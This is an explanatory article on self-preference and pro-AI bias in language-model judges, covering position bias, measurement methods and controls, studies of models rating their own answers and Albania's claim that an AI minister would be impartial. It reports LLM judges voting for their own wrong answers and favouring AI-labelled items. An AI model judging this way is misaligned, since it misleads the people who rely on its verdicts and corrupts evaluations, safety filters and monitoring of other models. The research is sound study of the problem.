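# Self-preference and pro-AI bias in language model judgments

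## Language models as judges, and the case for thinking them disinterested

Self-preference is the tendency of an AI system, when it judges texts, to favour its own output more than the quality of that output warrants. Pro-AI bias is the broader tendency to favour AI over human or other non-AI alternatives. The bias may be towards text written by an AI, anything labelled as AI, or AI as a subject. Researchers study both tendencies in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people increasingly use these models to score, compare and choose. The findings bear on a hope, which some governments have begun to voice, that a machine in public office would treat everyone alike because it has no money to make and no relatives to help.

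### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, called parameters, which developers adjust in stages. In pre-training, they run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the parameters to bring its predictions closer to the words that actually follow.

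A base model continues text fluently but often makes a poor assistant. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two models about bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve, then asked for three examples of how such purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model, repeated itself about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B trained further on good conversations, explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

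Developers then train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, by giving it sample answers to imitate. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and developers adjust its parameters so that it produces more answers like the ones people chose.

After training, users steer a model with a prompt, the text it responds to. The company or programmer running the service can place a system prompt before the user's text, giving standing instructions and describing the model's role. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) say in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that ChatGPT's system prompt is widely believed to begin by stating that the model is ChatGPT and was trained by OpenAI. They also used the programmers' interface, which adds no such statement, to ask OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a question that presupposed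 they were Claude, a rival model by Anthropic. Both answered that they were Claude 2.0. A model's answers about its own identity can therefore depend on a single sentence written by someone else.

### How a model judges

To use a language model as a judge, someone only has to write a prompt that contains the material and an instruction to assess it. The text that the model produces next is the verdict. A large language model used this way is called an LLM judge, whether it assesses texts, options or people. Researchers can often also see the probability that the model assigns to each possible vote. A judge that votes for candidate A may have given A a probability of 95% or only 51%.

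Zheng and colleagues describe the usual formats. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one text a score. In pairwise comparison, it sees two candidates and must pick the better one or, in some versions, declare a tie. Either format can include a reference solution, which matters where the judge is weak. In one test, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a worked solution. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences that scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

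The method spread because it is cheap and its early results were good. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

A well-known defect of pairwise comparison is position bias, a judge's tendency to pick a candidate because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showing every pair to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 returned the same verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases, partly because of a bias towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, the figure fell to 11%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. The researchers suspected that the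 bias came from the training data or the models' left-to-right processing of text, but left the question open.

Newer judges also show position bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of models that judge images as well as text, found that some were far more likely than others to keep their verdicts when the order changed. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges and remedies against seven biases, and position is still one of them.

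The standard remedy for position bias is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped. Cautious researchers then count a win only when the same candidate wins both times, and call everything else a tie. Others average over the two orders, or assign positions at random across many comparisons. Averaging removes the advantage of being listed first, but it leaves a distortion that can hide a judge's other preferences.

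Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, give the arithmetic for how a judge's preference for the first item can hide its preference for AI-written text. A judge might pick the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and pick the AI text nine times out of ten in the remaining 20% of cases. If each pair is shown in both orders, the AI text comes first half the time, so it gets half of the 80% (40 points) plus nine-tenths of the 20% (18 points), for an observed preference of 58%. A reader would take that for a mild preference, though the judge could be picking the AI text 90% of the time when content decides. In general, if a judge settles a share *f* of its decisions by position alone and picks the AI text in a share *p* of the rest, the observed preference is *f*/2 + (1 − *f*)*p*, which approaches 50% as *f* grows.

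The 90% is an upper bound, because a real judge that picks the first item 80% of the time will have picked some of those items for their content. The worry is still practical, because in the study's data Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product 73% of the time and GPT-4 chose the first film equally often. Qwen2.5 72B leaned the other way on scientific abstracts, choosing the first only 40% of the time.

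### Where models judge now

Model evaluation is the longest-established use of LLM judges. Developers have them compare a new model's answers with an old one's, and also use their verdicts in training in place of the human comparisons described above. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) write in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a biased judge could contaminate fine-tuning, the building of safety filters and the monitoring of other models. Companies that build products with language models use judges as well. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing such products, accepts judges as a screening tool in some settings but warns that good agreement with people on chat questions does not establish reliability in every field.

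The evidence here on hiring and purchasing comes from experiments that imitate those tasks, so it shows how models make such decisions but not how many firms have delegated them. Lehr and colleagues had models evaluate job candidates. Laurito and colleagues had them recommend one of two products from a marketplace, on the assumption that shoppers and firms will soon leave such choices to AI assistants. Albania provides a more concrete case in public purchasing. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, has announced a system in which AI would help to write technical specifications, calculate spending limits and examine bids. People would still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency.

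### The argument that a machine has no cousins

Albania is also where a government has argued most openly for machine officials. In September 2025 Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister in charge of public tenders, and promised that they would be entirely free of corruption. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025) reports his reasons, which were that Diella needs no pay and that "she has no personal interests, she has no cousins". Semini's *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025) reports that Diella's speech to parliament likewise claimed "no personal ambition or interests".

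The argument concerns AI delegates, meaning AI systems with authority to decide for others, for instance to award contracts or settle disputes. It does not depend on Diella, which is hardly such a system yet. Rama said that he was not delegating final decisions, and an IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence of a system that decides on its own.

The case for thinking language models disinterested starts from the claim that interests corrupt officials. Corrupt officials take money, help relatives, and protect their careers by pleasing whoever can promote or punish them. Plato's ideal rulers could not own property or raise families, and *Plato Meets Artificial Intelligence* explains these rules as a way to prevent conflicts of interest. Modern states have milder rules that require officials to declare their assets and stand aside if a brother submits a bid. Rama calls Albania a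 nation of cousins, where everyone knows somebody. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he contrasts this with technology, which he says has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals.

Taken literally, the claim that a language model has none of these interests is hard to dispute. A model has no money to make, no family to place in jobs and no old age to provide for. The idea is older than Diella. IEET's *Should Politicians be Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, an interview with Mark Waser, includes the line that "AI has no family, no clan". Lehr and colleagues give a psychological version of the argument before testing it. Human self-regard plausibly evolved because it helped people survive, and it grows with an identity formed over years of social life. Language models have had no comparable evolution or childhood, most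 people assume they are not sentient, and their training pushes them to be agreeable to others. One might therefore expect them to be more neutral evaluators than people.

The conclusion is that an AI delegate lacks what corrupts, and so would be a safer official than a human being.

Most critics in Albania objected to the people around the machine. Lutfi Dervishi, a political scientist quoted by Arab News, warned that if a corrupt system supplies manipulated data, Diella will "merely legitimize old corruption with new software". His warning gained some force when, according to El País, anti-corruption prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of tender rigging. These objections are serious, but a defender can answer them without giving up the argument, by asking for honest builders, clean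 data and outside audits.

Even if Diella's builders were honest, the argument for its impartiality would have a gap. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama claimed that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. The first two immunities more or less follow from having no interests, since a bribe requires someone who wants money and a threat requires someone with something to lose. Favouritism requires only a decision-maker who treats one party better than the merits justify. Greed and kinship are common human causes of that, but other causes are possible. To conclude that Diella is impartial, the argument has to assume that a judge with nothing to gain has no other reason to favour one party.

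Position bias can make a judge unfair even when the judge has nothing to gain, because a judge with this bias picks whichever bid it reads first. An administrator can spread the effect evenly by shuffling the bids. A preference for certain authors would be harder to deal with, since an author's style stays in the text whatever the reading order.

### Three tendencies that often share a name

Researchers have suspected this kind of preference since they began studying LLM judges systematically. In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and that Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that their data could not settle whether the self-preference was real.

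Later work has found several tendencies that are easy to confuse, though a judge may have one without the others. One is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. Roytburg and colleagues examined 324 comparisons between an answer by Google's Gemma 2 9B and a rival's, in which a panel of three other models had judged Gemma's answer worse. When Gemma was the judge, it still had a 43.5% chance, on average, of voting for its own answer. When the researchers replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one by another model, the figure fell by 22.9 percentage points. So about half of the apparent self-preference depended on Gemma having written the answer, and the rest would have gone to any poor answer. For the smallest Qwen 2.5 models in the same test, this correction removed all of the apparent self-preference.

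Favouring AI-written text differs from self-preference because the text can come from any language model, not only the judge. Laurito and colleagues paired human-written product advertisements with GPT-4's descriptions of the same products, without naming the author of either. Language models chose the product with the GPT-4 description 89% of the time, while human research assistants chose it 36% of the time. The study used only six assistants for each type of text, and the models it tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old.

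A model can also favour things labelled as AI, even when it isn't judging AI-written text. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) had 11 models estimate salaries from short job descriptions. They took 495 pairs of closely matched real jobs, one with an AI-related title and one without, and swapped the titles while leaving the occupation, place, industry, year and number of posts unchanged. The AI title alone raised the predicted salary by about 10%. In the official wage records, the AI jobs in those pairs paid 2.7% more.

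## How self-preference is defined and measured

The simplest measure of self-preference is the share of votes a judge gives to its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, call this share the self-preference ratio. A high ratio is weak evidence of bias, because the judge's own answers may be better.

Comparing a model's verdicts with those of a second judge is not enough to show whether the model favours its own answers, because the second judge may be biased too. For *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two large models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, judge the same pairs of answers, one by each model. (The figure after a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters.) Qwen awarded its own answers 52.3% of the wins and Llama awarded them 50.0%, which taken alone would suggest that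 Qwen slightly favoured itself. A panel of three other models awarded Qwen's answers 54.5%. By that standard, Qwen underrated its own answers and Llama favoured its own.

Any definition of self-preference needs a standard of quality outside the judge. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses human annotators as that standard, so a judge shows self-preference when it scores its own text above texts that the annotators consider at least as good. The hard part is finding out which texts are equally good, and researchers have tried answer keys, panels of models and human raters.

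### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg and colleagues express the definition mathematically. Their self-preference score is the average probability, over a set of questions, that the judge votes for its own answer over a rival's. The win rate is the share of those questions on which the judge's answer ranks first by an independent standard. Bias is the self-preference score minus the win rate.

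This bias combines two errors. Let *a* be the win rate, *b* the judge's average vote for its own answer where that answer is better, and *w* its average vote for its own answer where that answer is worse. Then:

self-preference score = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

bias = (1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × (1 − *b*)

The bias consists of the votes a judge gives its own answers when they deserve to lose (unearned credit) and the votes it withholds from them when they deserve to win (unrecognised merit).

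Suppose a judge's answers win 60% of the time, and it votes for them with an average probability of 0.90 when they are better and 0.40 when they are worse. Its self-preference score is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70, so its bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Voting for its own worse answers adds 0.16 to the bias, and failing to vote for its own better answers subtracts 0.06.

A judge with a bias of zero can still make both errors, because one offsets the other. If the same judge voted for its better answers with a probability of only 0.73, its unrecognised merit would rise to 0.16 and its bias would be zero, but it would still vote for its losing answers with a probability of 0.40.

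The measure is also misleading for judges that guess. A judge that votes at random gives every answer 0.50. If its own answers win 20% of the time, its measured bias is 0.30, and if they win 80% of the time, it is −0.30. These two judges are equally bad at judging and differ only in how well they write. Weak models often write badly and judge badly, so this measure tends to make them look self-preferring.

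Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on *w*, which they call illegitimate self-preference. The win rate does not affect *w*, but guessing still does, since a judge that votes at random has a *w* of 50%.

### A control that leaves out the judge's own text

To measure how much of *w* comes from authorship, the researchers used the substitution described earlier as a control, replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's answer that lost to the same rival on the same question. If the judge in the example gives the other model's answer 0.35, only 0.05 of the original 0.40 comes from the judge having written the answer.

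The control is needed because a model that failed a question often can't judge answers to it well, so it will sometimes vote for a bad answer whoever wrote it. The researchers define self-preference as any excess over that rate when the bad answer is the model's own. They compute the excess for each question, averaging when several models supplied a losing answer, and test whether its mean is above zero.

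The researchers repeated four earlier experiments with the control, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. Three datasets have answers that a program can check: MATH500 (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, also has an answer key. The standard came from a panel of models for open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval), truthfulness and translation, and from GPT-5 for two collections of news summaries. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the votes.

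The rows below come from their results. The excess is in percentage points.

| Judge | Dataset | Average vote for its own worse answer | Excess over its vote for others' worse answers | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 | 873 |
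| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

On QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B gave a third of the vote to its own wrong answers, which earlier studies would have reported as self-preference. But it gave about 41% to other models' wrong answers, so if anything it favored its own less.

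The control also changes which judges look worst. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B voted for its own inferior answers more than twice as often as Qwen2.5 32B. But none of the 0.5B model's votes depended on authorship, while more than half of the 32B model's did.

### What the figure of 89.6% measures

The paper uses its headline figure, 89.6%, in two ways. The abstract uses it to describe the experiments that remain statistically significant after the control, while the introduction gives it as the average share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for.

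For each combination of judge and dataset, the researchers calculated the percentage by which illegitimate self-preference falls after subtracting the control. It falls by 47.4% for Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval and by 122.7% for Llama 3.1 8B on QuALITY, where the control is larger than the original figure. The unweighted average over the 50 combinations that do not involve GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 is 89.6%, so on average about nine-tenths of the votes that these judges gave to their own inferior answers would also have gone to another model's inferior answer.

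Of all 54 combinations, 28 keep a statistically significant excess and 21 show an excess of zero or less, so the average reduction does not mean that nine judges in ten are unbiased. The average also gives a combination with 20 cases the same weight as one with 2,000, and reductions of more than 100% raise it. If each of those counted as exactly 100%, the average would be about 85%. That is still a very large reduction, but some judges, such as Gemma 2 9B, keep an excess of more than 20 points.

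The excess is more reliable when the substitute answers are close in quality to the judge's own. Substitutes only have to lose to the same rival, and one losing answer can be much worse than another. The GPT-4 result looks doubtful because its substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose losing summaries may well have been better than GPT-4's. The large negative excess could then reflect the lower quality of GPT-4's summaries rather than a bias against them.

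A judge might also favour its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when it works through the question again. It would then favour any answer containing that mistake, whoever wrote it. To control for this, the researchers ran a version in which the substitutes contained the same wrong answer as the judge's. In another version, they used only models of similar overall ability. Both gave results consistent with the main ones, though less precise. Leaving out models from the judge's own family also changed the results little.

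The researchers attribute the votes under the control to uncertainty, but this explanation has weaker support than the control itself. Their evidence is based on entropy, a measure of how undecided a vote is, which is highest at 50–50 and zero at certainty. A judge's entropy when it assessed its own losing answers correlated strongly (0.85) with its entropy when it assessed the substitutes. But entropy doesn't show which answer a vote favours. Votes of 40% and 60% have the same entropy, so a judge could shift from one to the other when assessing its own text without any change in entropy. The correlation suggests that hard questions stay hard whoever wrote the answers, but it cannot rule out favouritism on those questions.

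### Checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues ran one of the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated. They compared 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with the same seven opponents on MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and could declare a tie. To separate accuracy from preference for one's own answers, the researchers calculated two further figures from the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of a judge's votes for its own answer in which that answer was correct. The harmful self-preference propensity is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer, out of those where its answer was wrong and the opponent's was right. This second measure is close to Roytburg and colleagues' *w*, but it counts verdicts instead of averaging probabilities.

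Both figures can be high at once, and for strong models they were. When Qwen2.5 72B voted for itself on MATH500, it was right 96.6% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it voted for itself 86% of the time. In a hypothetical example, a model and its opponent disagree on 100 problems, and the model is right on 95 of them. It votes for itself on all 95 and on four of the five it got wrong. Of its 99 votes for itself, 96% are correct, but it also voted for itself on 80% of the problems it got wrong.

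The first figure may be enough for ranking models, because the errors are few, but the second matters more to someone who was right when the judge was wrong. The stronger models did worse on the second measure, especially in mathematics and general knowledge. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers 73% of the time.

An answer key is the firmest standard available, but an 86% rate of defending errors does not show 86% self-preference, because a judge may also favor other models' wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the MATH500 test with probabilities, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers about 34%. The difference is the 20 points in the table above, and it is based on only 20 cases.

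### Panels of models

Most requests to language models have no reference answer, so Chen, Wang and colleagues use the judgments of a panel of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 instead. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own responses minus the win rate the panel gives them. This is Roytburg and colleagues' measure of bias, with the panel as the independent standard.

The researchers derive the score from a simple model of voting. Each answer has a quality, and a biased judge adds a bonus to its own. If *g* is the true quality of the judge's answer minus that of the rival's, and *k* is the bonus, the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(*g* + *k*), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(*g*). The DBG score is the average difference between these two probabilities.

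Since the curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, the same bonus has more effect when the answers are close in quality. A bonus of 0.5 raises the probability from 50% to 62% when the answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when the judge's answer is better by 3. A low DBG score can therefore mean that the judge is fair or that its answers were much better or worse than the other model's.

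The panel is fallible. The researchers compared it with human annotators on 100 pairs of answers by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The panel gave the larger model 66% of the wins and the annotators gave it 63%, but they agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. An average over many pairs can still be accurate if such disagreements cancel out. They affect a figure like *w* more, because it requires sorting individual answers into better and worse.

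*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses outside judges differently, on answers to medical questions. Its measure, Answer Rank Bias, keeps the answer fixed and compares the rank given by the model that wrote it with the rank given by outside judges. Every judge in the study ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and the difference persisted after corrections for position and for generous scoring. This result weighs against the finding that most self-preference vanishes under controls, but it addresses a different question. A model with a mistaken idea about a treatment will rank its own answer too high, and may do the same for any answer that contains the mistake. Answer Rank Bias does not check whether the model also ranks those other answers too high.

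### Human scores and a regression

A judge can also differ from human raters simply by being more lenient with everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use regression, a statistical method that estimates several influences on a score at once, to separate leniency from self-preference. In simplified form, their equation is:

judge's score = leniency + *β* × human score + *γ* (if the judge wrote the text) + *λ* (if a model from the same family wrote it)

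Here *β* measures how closely the judge's scores follow those of human raters, *γ* is the bonus for its own text, and *λ* is the bonus for text from related models. In the researchers' example, *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25, and there is no leniency. If human raters score two texts at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to text from an unrelated source and 0.65 to its own.

The team collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and logical correctness, and the nine models then scored the same answers. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores would predict. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. The analysis also found bias in favor of models from the judge's own family, which a comparison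 between a judge and unrelated models would miss.

These estimates depend on the human scores being a good measure of quality, and the annotators' agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.28. The researchers point out that this statistic is unreliable when most ratings cluster around the same score, and that all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time. But noisy scores are a problem for the regression because, if a model writes better answers in ways that it detects and the annotators miss, the regression counts the difference as a bonus the model gives itself. Roytburg and colleagues also object that *γ* does not distinguish harmful from legitimate self-preference. A bonus does not distort a ranking if the judge's text deserved to come first anyway.

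### Judging choices instead of prose

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models prefer their own choices when writing style is held constant. They gave ten models the same pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a setting, and asked each model, 30 times, to select the 20 most useful for a single story. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one. Although the ingredients were worded identically for every model, a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

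The study also tested more recent models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before any correction, GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points above the others and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points above, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points below. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, the ten judges still gave their own selections an average bonus of 0.18 points. However, two of the judges hardly distinguished between selections, placing at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Without those two, the bonus was 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero.

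Excluding judges after seeing their ratings can skew a result, so the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let the size of the bonus vary between judges. They again found no significant self-preference on average, but they found large differences between judges. A positive bias in some judges and a negative one in others would produce the same average. The result is good evidence against a general tendency of recent models to favour their own choices. It is weaker evidence about whether they favour their own prose, because the judges were not shown text in their own style.

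### Whether more capable models are fairer judges

Better models seem to be fairer judges, as measured by the DBG score. Chen, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval. The 0.5B model had a DBG score of 41.7%, and the 14B model had a score of 2.1%. The researchers concluded that people should use larger models as judges.

The control reverses this result. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers from that experiment and found that the 0.5B model voted for worse answers about half the time, whether or not it had written them. Its DBG score was high because it guessed when judging and wrote poor answers, like the imaginary guesser above. The 14B model seldom voted for its own worse answers, but its vote for them was 9.2 points higher than its vote for other models' worse answers. Across the Qwen2.5 series on AlpacaEval, this difference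 was zero or slightly negative up to 3B, then 4.9 points at 7B, 9.2 at 14B and 11.9 at 32B. On MMLU, it rose from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B.

Qwen is the clearest case, but it is not enough to establish a general rule. On MATH500, all four Llama models, from 3B to 70B, had a slightly negative excess. Larger models also fail fewer questions, so their figures rest on fewer cases. Because they write fewer losing answers, they have fewer chances to unfairly favour their own. A larger model can therefore do less damage overall than a small one, even if it is more biased when its own answer loses.

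Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models for self-preference, most of them newer than those that Roytburg and colleagues tested. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give each model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval tasks a score out of 10, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. A choice counted only if the model made it consistently, with the answers shown in both orders. The researchers measured self-preference as the share of comparisons in which a model consistently chose its own answer, minus a baseline, which was the share in which it consistently chose a designated answer when neither was its own.

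Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed a bias near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. These mixed results are hard to reconcile with the idea that self-preference is inherent to language models.

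To measure ability, the researchers checked how often each model picked the better of two answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Across the 20 models, ability was a poor predictor of bias in either direction. The correlation was about 0.17, which is too small in a sample of that size to distinguish from zero. Among the 13 models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8, and three were in between. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 had the same ability score, 82%, but biases of 2.4 and 22.6 points. The results support a weaker claim than the abstract, which suggests that advanced capabilities sometimes go with more bias.

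This agrees with Roytburg and colleagues that a capable judge is not necessarily fair, but it does not confirm the increase with model size that they found in Qwen. Yang and colleagues match answers for quality, good or bad, while Roytburg and colleagues look only at questions on which the judge's answer lost, so the same model can get different results under the two controls. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of −15.1 points in Yang and colleagues' test, but in Roytburg and colleagues' test it had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU and −3.8 on MATH500. A single number for how much a model favours itself would be misleading, because the result depends on the task and on what the judge is compared with.

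Subtracting Yang and colleagues' baseline also does not remove a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, although they present it as doing so. Their formula counts every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer taking one turn as the designated one. A judge that always chose the longer answer, or followed any other consistent taste, would therefore pick the designated answer exactly half the time. The baseline does correct for judges that change their verdict with the order of the answers, but a model that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself. Roytburg and colleagues' control has a milder form of the same weakness, because the judge's own losing answer may have a style that the substitutes lack. Both measures can show that a judge favours its own text, but not that it does so because the text is its own.

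## Why a model favours its own text

Roytburg and colleagues' control removes most of the measured effect, but some judges still favour their own text. They might do so because they recognise the text, because its wording is familiar to them, or because they prefer the style they write in. Related models make these explanations harder to separate, since they often write alike and share training data. Researchers can test the explanations by giving a judge similar texts by other authors and reworded versions of its own texts.

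### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They use "self-recognition" to mean a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others, and do not claim that a model has any notion of itself.

Researchers took 2,000 news articles, each with a human-written summary, from the XSum and CNN/Daily Mail collections. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise the same articles, then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In one test they asked the model to pick the summary it had written, and in another the one it preferred. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the model's answer probabilities across the two.

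Only GPT-4 was much better than chance at recognition. It gave its own summary an average probability of 67% on XSum and 75% on CNN/Daily Mail, while the other two models stayed within four points of 50%. GPT-4 also favoured its own summaries most, with average preferences of 71% and 91%. Human annotators liked GPT-4's summaries too, but they chose them over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. (GPT-4's averages also include comparisons with human summaries.)

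To find out whether recognition and preference move together, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles. As a control, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on CNN/Daily Mail:

| What GPT-3.5 learned to do | Training articles | Average probability for its own summary when asked which it wrote | Average probability for its own summary when asked which it preferred |
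|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 48% | 43% |
| Pick its own summary | CNN/Daily Mail | 96% | 97% |
| Pick its own summary | XSum | 74% | 75% |
| Pick the more readable summary | CNN/Daily Mail | 62% | 63% |
| Pick the longer summary | CNN/Daily Mail | 17% | 19% |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | CNN/Daily Mail | 18% | 17% |
| Always answer "1" | CNN/Daily Mail | 50% | 50% |

The two columns are almost identical. The researchers found a linear relationship between recognition and preference across their models and datasets, and the models trained on unrelated tasks fell on the same line. They also checked whether training had simply made the models better writers, but on average evaluators slightly preferred the original models' summaries.

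The evidence from Llama 2 is less clear. The researchers report that it passed 90% accuracy after training on 500 articles, but in their detailed results, its own summaries received an average probability of only 45% on XSum and 59% on CNN/Daily Mail when it was trained and tested on the same collection.

Panickssery and colleagues regard the control tasks as support for their hypothesis, but the row for length suggests another explanation. A model trained to pick the longer summary gave its own summary only 17% when asked which one it had written. Probably its own summaries tended to be shorter, and it kept picking the longer one whatever the question was. Similarly, the model trained on recognition may have kept picking its own summary when asked about quality. Recognition and preference would then rise together because training had led the model to treat the two questions as the same.

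Even if training creates a causal link between self-recognition and self-preference, that link may be absent in an untrained judge. Untrained models did show a correlation between the two. On XSum, the more confident GPT-3.5 was that it had written a summary, the more strongly it tended to prefer that summary (a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But a model that cannot tell who wrote a text might claim the better one as its own, which would produce the same correlation. The researchers accept that a correlation cannot prove their hypothesis, and they had no way to trace the cause inside the models.

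Another experiment involved no training. The researchers labelled each summary with its source, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped. On XSum, GPT-4's average preference for its own summary was 73% with correct labels and 32% with swapped ones. GPT-3.5's fell from 61% to 46%. On average, both models therefore favoured whichever summary carried their own label. On CNN/Daily Mail, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's preference only from 94% to 89%. It hardly changed Llama 2's preference on either dataset.

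Like later experiments that tell a model its identity, the swap shows that information about authorship can change a verdict. It does not show that GPT-4 infers authorship when there is no label. On CNN/Daily Mail, something in the summaries evidently affected GPT-4's verdicts more than the name attached to them did.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested recognition without retraining the judges. It asked nine judges with publicly available parameters whether they had written each output, then split each judge's own outputs by its answer. Self-preference was stronger for the outputs they recognised, especially on programming tasks. The result fits the recognition hypothesis, but it has the same weakness as the correlation in untrained GPT-3.5, because the outputs a judge identifies as its own may also be the ones it rates as most typical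 or most competent.

### Familiarity

A model acting as a judge could favour its own text without identifying the author, because the wording is predictable to it. Researchers measure this predictability with perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the words in a text.

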